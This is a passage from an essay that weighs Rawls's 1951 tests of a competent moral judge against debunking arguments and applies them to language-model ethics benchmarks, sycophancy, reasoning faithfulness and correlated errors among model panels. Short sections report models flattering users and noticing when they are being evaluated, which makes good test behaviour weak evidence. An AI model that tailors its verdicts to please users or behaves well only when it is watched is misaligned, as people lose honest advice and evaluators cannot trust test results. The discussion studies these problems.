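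That is a fair reading of Rawls, but it makes the filter sound more effective than it is. To exclude a judgment that comes from a distorting emotion, somebody first has to recognise the distortion. The philosophers in the experiments would probably have called their answers considered.

The second argument does not rely on distortion. Tersman illustrates it with the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. His widow picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up, and a court convicted him mainly on her evidence. The appeal court acquitted him after learning that she had heard beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic. The other men in the line-up were police officers, and as a social worker she knew the signs of alcoholism. She might have been right about Pettersson, but she would probably have chosen him even if he had been innocent. Tersman calls this a debunking explanation because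 it accounts for her testimony without assuming that it is true. Similarly, if evolution explains why people would condemn pushing the stranger whether or not it is worse than throwing the switch, their condemnation is no evidence that it is worse.

But Tersman thinks this argument, if it works, also undermines the axioms Singer wants to keep. Singer says that Christianity shaped our views on suicide. It also taught people to extend love beyond their family and tribe, even to their enemies. That teaching could explain why Sidgwick found it self-evident that every individual's good matters equally, whether or not the claim is true.

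Singer would reply that his axioms come from reason. He argues that natural selection would not have produced a general love of mankind, so the belief that five deaths are worse than one must have a different source from our horror at pushing a man off a bridge. He calls this belief something like a rational intuition. Tersman answers that having reasoned about a belief doesn't make it reliable, because a clever person who believes in angels can reason about how many of them fit on the point of a needle. We would still need an account of how moral truths influence what people believe, and Tersman doubts that anyone can give one.

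If Singer claims only that some emotions distort judgment, Rawls can improve his filter for considered judgments. But if Singer claims that we should distrust any judgment whose causes would have produced it whether or not it was true, he seems to lose his own starting points too. Even an ethics based on reason alone needs someone to judge which axioms are reasonable, and that person's upbringing may have shaped their judgment. This does little to help Rawls, however, because Tersman concludes that the debunking argument threatens every method of justifying moral beliefs.

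Mikhail replies that judgments shaped by upbringing can still be evidence of a capacity. A girl who grows up in Lyon speaks French because the people around her do, but her sentences also show that she has a capacity for language. Similarly, someone's religion may determine which promises she thinks sacred, but her judgments still show that she can tell a broken promise from an impossible one. This is a good reason to keep studying such judgments. But Rawls wanted evidence of a capacity for *knowing* right and wrong, and showing that people can make moral distinctions isn't enough for that.

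### A prejudice passes through the 1951 filter

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls lists conditions that seem designed to exclude prejudice. To test them against a particular prejudice, suppose a farmer dies without a will in a country whose law doesn't settle who inherits. His daughter has run the farm for ten years and has no other work. His son has a good job in town but would like to have the land. People in the region have always given farms to sons.

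| Rawls's condition | What it excludes | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from consequences | A verdict for the son by a judge who fears that her village will shun her | The same verdict by a judge who sincerely agrees with the village |
| Nothing to gain | The verdict of the son's business partner | The verdicts of men who benefit from the custom, but not from this case |
| An actual conflict of interests | Taboos on conduct that affects nobody else | Customs about who gets land, work or authority |
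| Careful inquiry and a fair hearing | Verdicts by judges who never checked whether the daughter can run a farm | The conviction that land belongs with sons, however well she runs it |
| Certitude | The verdict of a judge who has begun to doubt the custom | The verdict of a judge who never has |
| Stability | A custom that competent judges elsewhere don't share | A custom that nearly all societies have shared |
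| No conscious use of ethical principles | A verdict that a judge deduces from a religious doctrine about sons | The verdict of a judge who has forgotten the doctrine but still feels that sons come first |

Rawls's filter excludes some of Singer's examples. Many sexual taboos and some views on suicide don't concern conflicts between people's interests, so Rawls never collects them. The stability condition removes prejudices that belong to one region or religion, at least if the judges come from different enough places.

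But two of the conditions make Singer's problem worse. The requirement of certitude excludes people who have started to question what they learnt as children. The rule against consciously applying principles excludes the judge who can say which doctrine she relies on, even though other people could then examine and criticise it. It keeps the judge who no longer knows where her conviction came from, although Singer warns about exactly this kind of judgment.

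The condition on gain also leaves a gap, because it covers only immediate and personal profit. A man with sisters may have inherited a farm under the same custom thirty years ago. He gains nothing from this case, but he may have strong reasons not to want to think the custom unjust.

The best protection against inherited prejudice is probably sympathetic knowledge, because some people would lose their prejudice if they imagined what the farm means to the daughter. But Rawls leaves the verdict to the judge's sense of justice, and if the judge learnt as a child that it is just for land to go to sons, her sense of justice is itself prejudiced. She could understand the daughter's disappointment perfectly and still decide for the son.

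If every competent judge has learnt the same prejudice, their agreement won't reveal the mistake, but Rawls's later tests might. Verdicts about food, water and wages, made without considering the claimant's sex, could support the principle that stronger needs come first. That principle favours the daughter, and judges who notice the conflict may come to feel that they were wrong about the farm. This works only if enough of their other verdicts are free of the prejudice. It would fail if *all* our particular judgments had bad origins, as Singer suggests they might, but neither he nor the psychologists have shown that they all do.

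A researcher could also strengthen the filter, as Tersman proposes. She could describe the farm dispute to half the judges as it happened, and tell the other half that the brother has run the farm and the sister works in town. Rawls would have to relax his rule against hypothetical cases to allow this. If both halves gave the farm to the brother, the researcher would know that his sex had decided the matter, not the ten years of work. Some judges would be embarrassed and change their minds. Others would say that sex ought to decide it, and the experiment would not show that they are wrong.

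## How do AI systems fare against Rawls's tests of a competent judge?

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) name Rawls's 1951 paper as a forerunner of Delphi, their prominent AI program that takes a short description of conduct and returns a moral judgment. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments. Delphi matched the crowd's judgment 92.8 per cent of the time on situations outside its training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of that period. These scores are now only of historical interest, but the claim that Rawls's paper is a forerunner needs correcting.

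Jiang and colleagues describe Rawls's 1951 procedure as "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people". This leaves out both the competent judges and the restriction to actual conflicts of interest. Many of Delphi's situations, such as throwing a metal ball or mowing the lawn with a broken mower, involve no conflicting claims. Jiang and colleagues also say that Rawls added top-down constraints in 1971, although his 1951 tests already allowed a principle to overrule some judgments. Delphi contains no principles that a person could read and apply, so even if its judgments matched the crowd's perfectly, it would not be an explication in Rawls's sense.

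Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticise the first version of Delphi on other grounds. Its developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, an account of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that anyone who builds a system to judge new situations is already saying what people ought to do. They also doubt that the data represent a wide variety of people, since the crowd workers whose backgrounds are known were mostly white and North American. Three workers checked whether each free-text judgment was plausible, and the majority decided, whereas Rawls would have discarded a judgment on which competent people split two to one.

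Their main objection is that an average of opinions can't replace ethics, because people form moral views through debate and dissent from accepted norms. Rawls can agree with much of this, since he has competent judges debate the principles, but his stability condition discards the verdicts of lone dissenters.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Most researchers now study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them further to give useful answers. The models can discuss the nurse and the pianist fluently, but it is hard to know what that fluency shows.

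*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), which Haas and colleagues published in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that Haas and colleagues think tests of performance are not enough because a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem.

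UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, interviewed Joshua May, one of the philosophers who worked on the roadmap. He points out that language models have already been exposed to the moral test questions that experts have devised and the published discussion of them. The roadmap therefore recommends new questions, including some designed to detect whether a model is just predicting what people want to hear. It also recommends varying the details of each case, because a competent model's answer should change only when the morally relevant details do. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

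Like the roadmap, Rawls doesn't count someone as competent just for reaching the right verdict. But the roadmap's definition, unlike his, mentions morally appropriate answers, so somebody has to decide which answers those are.

Most evaluations are much further from Rawls. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. On a test like that, Frank, who refused to listen to the pianist, would score as well as Ruth, who heard both sides, because both decided for the nurse. Rawls also requires real-life cases, which only 14 of the papers used.

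Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. Drawing on Rawls's later political philosophy, they ask for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and any mistakes to be reasonable ones. The first requirement would still break the 1951 rule against excluding judges for what they conclude. It is a sensible precaution for a company about to release a chatbot, but a researcher who applied it would be wrong to then cite the chatbot's verdicts as independent support for the principles behind the acceptable range.

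Some researchers have instead asked people how good a model's moral advice seems. In the best-known result, Dillion and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model rivals an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. May says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. He objects that calling a model a moral expert implies more than that its advice sounds plausible. His objection seems right, because a preference for an answer shows how it strikes readers, and Rawls doesn't list persuasiveness as a mark of competence.

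### Noticing what matters in a case

Current language models probably meet Rawls's requirements of normal intelligence and average general knowledge. Knowledge of the particular case is harder to test, because a researcher who writes a short case has usually already selected the important facts. In real life, someone has to pick those facts out of a long story that includes irrelevant details. Snoswell and colleagues call this ability moral sensitivity. They found only one paper that gave models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant details.

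*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with six models. In the first, the models and some laypeople answered questions about twelve cases from earlier research. They had to say which features of each case mattered, how much and why, then reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point.

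The second experiment used twelve new cases, with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words removed. It also included professional philosophers. The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from the laypeople.

| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | Four better | Three worse |
| Weighing how much it matters | Three better | Two worse |
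| Giving reasons why it matters | One better | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | One better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | Four better | One better |

The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues gave each model a score β, with the laypeople at zero, so that the chance of an assessor preferring the model's answer to the layperson's is

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying what mattered in the published cases, which means that assessors would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the new cases, a preference rate of about 41 per cent.

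Unfamiliarity, as well as irrelevant details, may have contributed to the models' worse results. One of the published cases was the Heinz dilemma, about a man who can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife. It comes from a famous line of research in psychology, and the models' training data probably included many discussions of it. The new cases were unfamiliar and also contained irrelevant details, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

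The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any task. This fits the earlier findings about philosophers and bias, but it may also be because the assessors were members of the public. A person who can't see why a subtle point matters won't give credit for noticing it, which is Cholbi's credentials problem. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each case, so the models were competing with careful laypeople rather than typical ones.

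*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to the same case with and without noise, which was an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old conversation about something else. The study used 1,000 cases and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of both versions, and a separate program measured how close the two lists were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

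The lists for the clean and noisy versions had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but it apparently had little effect on which ones. The researchers also tested a far smaller model as a check. Its similarity fell to about 0.61 or below in several conditions, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

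This is better news for the models, but a high average can hide an important omission. The researchers matched each feature on one list with the closest feature on the other and averaged the results. Suppose a model lists five features of the clean case and finds four of them again in the noisy one, each with a similarity of 0.9. It misses the fifth, whose closest match scores only 0.6. The average is

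(4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84,

which is well within the range that the models achieved. If the missing feature is that the nurse works at night, the model has missed the point of the dispute. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues accept that their test is better at revealing failures than at certifying success.

They chose this method partly to avoid using one language model to grade another, which they compare to students marking each other's homework. To trust the grader on which features matter, one would already have to know that it has moral sensitivity, a problem Rawls would recognise. Their method avoids this by comparing a model only with itself. It relies on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models do well on clean cases.

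Rawls also requires careful inquiry and a fair hearing for everyone concerned. A chatbot usually hears from only one person. If the nurse asks it whether her neighbour, the pianist, should stop practising, he has no chance to reply. The chatbot can at best ask her what he would say, or decline to give a firm verdict until it knows more. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether models recognise when they need more information.

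### Reasons on both sides

*MoReBench* (2025) tests something close to Rawls's requirement that a judge look for reasons on both sides. For each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover, typically ten to thirty, and weighted them by importance. The model being tested writes an analysis, and a language model checks whether the analysis covers each point. Leading models covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points.

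Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result underrates the models. The models wrote analyses, and someone who writes an analysis doesn't mention everything she knows. The philosophers instead listed what an analysis should contain, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models that task too. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists some of the models covered on each task, over 100 dilemmas.

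| Model | When writing a list | When writing an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the considerations that philosophers think important. But Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at list-writing. This is probably because a list of fairly general points is easy to match, rather than because the small model knows more about moral dilemmas. For example, "considers the effects on everyone involved" fits almost any dispute.

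They have a stronger criticism of the philosophers' lists. By their count, 44 per cent broke the benchmark's own rule that points should be general, and rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. On 100 dilemmas, they also found that the philosophers' lists omitted more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models' lists omitted of the philosophers'. So a model may lose marks because the philosopher's list was too specific or too short.

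For Rawls, however, the mark of reasonableness is a habit. A reasonable person can give reasons on both sides when asked, and also looks for them whenever a question comes up. Someone who can recite every argument against his own view for a teacher, but never thinks of them when he has to decide something, lacks this habit. The analyses are therefore closer than the lists to what Rawls had in mind, even if the grading was too harsh.

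A model can also mention a reason without using it. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that *MoReBench* can reward a model for listing considerations that play no part in its conclusion, and penalise one that uses a consideration without stating it. A better test would change the reason and see how this affects the verdict. If a model says it favours the nurse because she works at night, it should be less likely to favour her when she works during the day.

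### Sympathetic knowledge without experience

A language model has no direct experience of the interests it weighs. For example, it has never had to work after a sleepless day. To meet Rawls's test of sympathetic knowledge, it would have to rely entirely on imagination, based only on its training data.

A model may know a good deal about the interests of night workers, since many people have written about night work. To test this, a researcher could ask 200 night workers how much they would give up for a quiet afternoon, then ask a model and some day workers to predict the answers. She should also include people who rarely write about their lives, because a model could easily predict the interests of people who write a lot well and everyone else's badly.

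None of the evaluations described above includes a test like this. The nearest evidence is EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark that Zhu and Lazar mention. It uses first-person video to test whether models understand what is appropriate in a physical and social situation, and the leading models did far worse than people. EgoNormia tests understanding of norms more than sympathy, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes well about a situation understands what it is like to be in it.

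Rawls also wants a judge to be *eager* to appraise other people's interests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that it is contested whether one should speak of moral competence in language models at all. If the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. One could answer on Rawls's behalf that eagerness matters because a reluctant person will do the work badly. If a model consistently appraised everyone's interests accurately, it might not matter whether it was eager. But a human judge's known concern for others gives some reason to expect care in new kinds of case, whereas with a model we might have only its record on past cases.

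### Reward, flattery and being watched

A language model easily meets Rawls's conditions about fear and gain if they are read literally, since it has no job to lose and no hope of personal profit. But developers train models by rewarding some answers over others, and people tend to reward answers they like. Zhu and Lazar cite research on how this kind of training affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

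The model is rewarded in training, before it gives a verdict, so it resembles a judge who grew up being praised for agreeing with people more than one who has taken a bribe. Rawls's conditions cover the consequences of a judgment, so they don't exclude a judge with that upbringing. But his reason for the conditions still applies, because a verdict that comes from a habit of pleasing people is a poor guide to what is just.

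A simple test for this is to have one user describe the dispute as the nurse and another as the pianist, with the same facts in both accounts. If a model sides with the nurse when she asks and with the pianist when he asks, it is responding to who is asking. A researcher could also distinguish flattery from the open-mindedness that Rawls requires. In half of the conversations, the user who dislikes the verdict would add a relevant fact, such as that this is the pianist's only audition for two years. In the other half, the user would only repeat that the verdict is wrong. A competent judge might change her mind after hearing the new fact, but should rarely do so otherwise.

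Being watched can also affect a verdict. An official who is fair only when an inspector is in the room isn't free from fear of the consequences. Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said so during evaluations. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on the unedited stream of information that a working system would receive, because the models then have to notice moral questions without prompting. This should also make the test harder to recognise.

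### How sure is a language model?

Rawls counts only judgments that the judge feels sure of. Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything, so a researcher has to use something she can observe, such as the confidence stated in the model's output or how often the model repeats its verdict.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the consistency of its judgments. Suppose a researcher puts the dispute over the piano to the same model twenty times, in separate conversations. Twelve answers favour the nurse and eight favour the pianist, each with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. A person who answered this way would not have certitude in any useful sense. The researcher should treat the model as having no settled judgment on the case, whatever its stated confidence.

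Calibration is a more demanding standard. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out as predicted. Nobody can check moral verdicts the way they check weather forecasts, but a model could predict what share of competent judges would agree with a verdict. If it predicts 70 per cent agreement for each of a hundred disputes, and on average about 70 per cent of the judges do agree, it is well calibrated about the judges' opinions.

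Kierans and colleagues explain why this would not be enough. They write the opinions of a population π on a question q as

P(j | q, π),

which is the share of people who would give each judgment j. A model could predict these shares perfectly without being able to construct a valid argument for any of the judgments. Still, such a model would be useful to someone following the 1951 procedure, since it could suggest which disputes are likely to produce the agreement that Rawls requires. She would then have to ask real judges.

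### Stability under rewording

Stability in Rawls's sense is agreement among different judges, but researchers who study language models usually ask whether one model gives the same answer when the wording changes. A model whose verdict depends on the wording can't reliably agree with other judges, but consistency isn't enough for agreement, since a model can be consistently wrong.

Several studies have found that small changes to a prompt can change a model's moral judgments. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that very subtle changes to the labels in the question could change the conclusions one would draw about a model's moral preferences. According to UAB Reporter, the roadmap describes a case in which models gave different, even opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they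 had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which unrelated emotional text shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases that were not very ambiguous.

This result is compatible with the more optimistic one from Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, who found that the same emotional stories made little difference when they asked models only which features of a case were relevant. A model could list both the nurse's sleep and the pianist's audition each time, yet weigh them differently and so decide for the nurse after a neutral story and for the pianist after a sad one. Together, the results suggest that models may be less reliable at weighing considerations than at listing them.

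Human judges, including philosophers, don't do well on this kind of test either, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiments showed. It would be unfair to disqualify a model for a weakness that competent people share. But a model can also fail in ways that few people would, such as changing its answer about whom a car should spare because the options had different labels.

Even a perfectly consistent model would count as only one judge, because a thousand answers from it are no more independent than a thousand copies of one person's letter. Models from different companies are slightly more independent of one another, but they learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Agreement among models therefore can't replace agreement among competent people from different societies.

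It can also be unclear which judge is being tested. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Haas and colleagues see a problem in models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. For example, a user can ask for a utilitarian answer and then a religious one. Snoswell and colleagues think a good adviser should be adjustable within reasonable limits, which makes sense if it serves communities with different values. But Rawls treats a judgment as evidence of the judge's own habits of thought. A researcher who wants to use a model's verdicts as such evidence has to keep the model and its instructions constant, and report both.

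### Written principles and the seventh condition

Rawls's last condition is that a judge must not reach a verdict by consciously applying ethical principles. Developers of language models often train them to follow written principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a published constitution that sets out the values it wants them to have. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, models learn the text of safety rules and reason about them before they answer.

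Suppose a company's document says that a model should give special weight to the interests of vulnerable people. A researcher wants to know whether this is a sound moral principle, so she collects the model's verdicts on 500 disputes and finds that they fit it 95 per cent of the time. If the training would have produced this result whether or not the principle was sound, the match multiplies the odds in the principle's favour by

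0.95 / 0.95 = 1,

so it provides no support at all. It shows only that the training worked.

The verdicts that don't fit the principle may be more interesting. If the model keeps deciding against the more vulnerable party in one kind of dispute, despite its training, something else must be influencing it. This could be a flaw in the training or a consideration the principle leaves out. The researcher could then ask competent people about disputes of that kind.

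A trained model might meet Rawls's condition in the same way as the nurse who no longer thinks of the rule she was taught about urgent patients. Nobody has a full record of what the nurse has learnt, but a researcher can read the company's document and see which principles the model's verdicts cannot support.

She can't assume that its verdicts are independent evidence for all other principles, though. Language models learn from much of what people have written, including a great deal of moral philosophy and many discussions of Rawls. A verdict that fits one of his seven principles may come from a summary of his work.

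Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes shows that they applied a principle. If the model writes that the company's principles favour the vulnerable and therefore the nurse should win, it has done what Desmond did when he calculated the greatest happiness, and Rawls would exclude the verdict. But a principle may have influenced the verdict even if the written reasoning mentions none. The training may have made the model favour vulnerable people without stating why, or the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

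Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, and that none checked whether the models had reached those verdicts for the reasons they gave. They recommend borrowing from research on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. If a model still decides for the nurse after someone replaces its reasons with reasons for the pianist, the written reasons probably had little to do with the decision.

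Faithful reasoning would not always help a model meet Rawls's seventh condition. Kierans and colleagues want to know whether a model can correctly derive a judgment from the principles of a given moral theory, and Snoswell and colleagues would like step-by-step reasoning that uses some plausible moral framework. A model that did this perfectly would fail the condition every time. These researchers want models that reason well and can explain themselves to others, while Rawls wanted verdicts that could test a principle, so the researchers are not making a mistake.

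A developer could test its own document's influence more directly by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one learns from the written principles, and giving both the same disputes. If both copies decide for the nurse, the document probably isn't the reason. If only the copy trained on the document does, its verdict can't count in favour of the principles. Both copies would still have learnt from the same books, so their verdicts would not be independent of moral philosophy in general.

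## Could a certificate on the 1951 model justify trusting an AI judge?

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to advise on disputes between patients, and someone offers the hospital a certificate for the model based on Rawls's 1951 procedure. Rawls never proposed such a certificate, so this section adapts his procedure to an AI system, keeping its steps in the same order.

In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu recommend a way to certify AI judgment that they call "competency badging". An AI system would earn separate badges for underlying abilities, and institutions could require certain badges for high-stakes uses. The paper lists four abilities: moral expertise, sensitivity to moral issues, coherence between stated beliefs and choices, and openness about the values behind an answer. Its definition of "expertise" includes arguing credibly for a solution, which Rawls doesn't require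 of a judge.

### A certificate for a dialysis unit

A certificate on Rawls's model would take four steps.

1. Test the system for the marks of competence, without scoring its verdicts.
2. Collect its verdicts on actual disputes, and keep those that meet the conditions for considered judgments.
3. Look for principles that reproduce those verdicts.
4. Put the principles to Rawls's four tests before human judges.

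In this invented example, the disputes are over evening places in a dialysis unit. Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and a patient typically spends several hours on one, three times a week. Patients who work or look after children during the day want the few evening places. The hospital has records of 200 past disputes.

Assessors first test the system for the marks of a competent judge. They bury important facts in long case notes, leave others out to see whether the system asks for them, and challenge its answers with and without new facts. They also ask eighty patients what an evening place is worth to them and compare the answers with the system's predictions. They don't record which patient the system favours.

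The hospital then gives the system the 200 records without the outcomes. Each record includes statements from both patients. Staff put every dispute to the system ten times in different words, and drop 40 because the verdict changes. They drop another 20 because the written reasoning applies an ethical principle. Competent people at hospitals in several countries then decide the remaining 140 disputes without seeing the system's verdicts.

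| What the human judges decide | Disputes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all agree with the system | 100 | The verdicts count as considered judgments |
| Nearly all decide the opposite way | 10 | The system's verdicts fail the stability condition |
| They divide | 30 | Nobody's verdicts are stable |

Rawls would discard the system's verdicts in the ten disputes where people agreed on a different verdict. The hospital should publish them, because they are its best evidence of where the system goes wrong. In the other hundred, any support for a principle comes mainly from the human judges. The system's verdicts add little, since staff would have dropped any that the judges rejected.

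The hospital now looks for principles. It first tries giving the place to the patient who would lose more by coming in the daytime, and drawing lots if both would lose about the same. This matches 93 of the 100 verdicts. In six of the other cases, the losses were about equal and the judges preferred the patient who had waited longer. The hospital therefore changes the principle so that staff draw lots only if the waiting times are equal too. The revised principle matches 99 verdicts.

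In the last case, the judges and the system all preferred a teacher to an unemployed man, although the man looked after his mother during the day and would have lost more. When the judges compare this verdict with the principle, they realise they had assumed an unemployed man's days were free. They withdraw the verdict, so the principle has passed the test of correction. Twelve other competent people then discuss the principle without the system and accept it. They also find its results reasonable in 24 of the 30 disputes that had divided the judges. In the other six, the patients would lose very different things, such as a job and time with a child, and the twelve can't agree how to compare these losses. The certificate therefore excludes disputes of that kind.

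Later, Tomas and Irene both ask for the same evening place. Each would lose about a quarter of their income by coming in the daytime, and Irene has waited three months longer. The system recommends Irene, and the principle gives the same result. If Tomas objects, the hospital can show him the principle and the tests it passed. The hospital doesn't have to mention the system, because in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* a decision is rational if a justifiable principle would yield it, whoever made the decision. The hospital has good reason to trust the principle, and to trust the system where their results match. Where no tested principle applies, the hospital would have to rely on the marks of competence to trust the system.

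### Do the human marks carry over to AI?

Rawls chose his marks of a competent judge in light of experience with people. Someone who can explain both sides of a dispute usually remembers both when deciding it, and someone who checks the facts in one dispute will probably check them in the next. Because these abilities tend to come together, a hospital can learn a good deal about a new member of its ethics committee from an interview and a few references.

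A language model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. In April 2025, Hubbard and colleagues gave four models choices between two serious moral values, such as making a factory safer or reducing its pollution. The models rated these choices about twice as difficult as choices between a moral value and something like profit. Yet they picked the same option in 87 per cent of 60 trials, whereas people split roughly evenly. Hubbard and colleagues compare this mismatch to crocodile tears. Some of the uniformity may come from the order of the options, because the favoured option was always first. In choices involving no moral value, the models also picked the first option 26 times and the second three times. Either way, the models' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to how they chose.

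Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89 per cent of moral questions. When annotators or models judged an action wrong, they chose from ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, to explain why. The overlap between two lists of principles, measured as the number on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.42 between people, 0.69 between leading models, and 0.35 between people and a group of models that included some weaker ones.

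The difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, since people also disagree with each other about the grounds. It doesn't matter for Rawls's test of fit, which compares only verdicts, but it could matter for new cases. If a person condemns a broken promise because it was a promise, and a model condemns it because it hurt someone, their verdicts will differ on a broken promise that hurts nobody.

Rawls's marks are necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, so failing them is a better reason to distrust a judge than passing them is to trust one. Even failing them may not be a good reason to distrust an AI, because a system might learn what patients need without the direct experience Rawls looks for in people.

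Researchers could try to extend Rawls's experience to AI by measuring the marks in forty different models and giving every model the same new disputes. They would then count the verdicts that rest on mistakes everyone later recognises, such as overlooking a claimant. If the models with better marks made fewer such mistakes, that would be some evidence for relying on the marks in AI. Researchers would have to repeat the study when training methods changed, and check that their tests measure the right thing. For example, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's inconsistency on repeated questions only partly predicts whether changing the scenario will reverse its verdict. The correlation was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, so the hospital's ten repetitions could miss many fragile verdicts.

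### How many judges is a panel of models worth?

A hospital that doubts one model might ask several and accept their unanimous verdict. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is that they provide as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. With no correlation, the panel is worth its full number, and with perfect correlation it is worth one judge.

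*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimated that human panels provide about twice as much independent information.

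Newer models don't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to that result.

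| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | How two sentences are related | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller models, each with two sets of instructions | Which answer is better | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Which answer is better | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

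More accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this across more than 350 models, even those from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The figure was 87 per cent in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In that study, a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer.

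Adding copies of one model helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that using five copies of a small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent information, but not always better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority verdict was right slightly less often than the majority verdict of a panel of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

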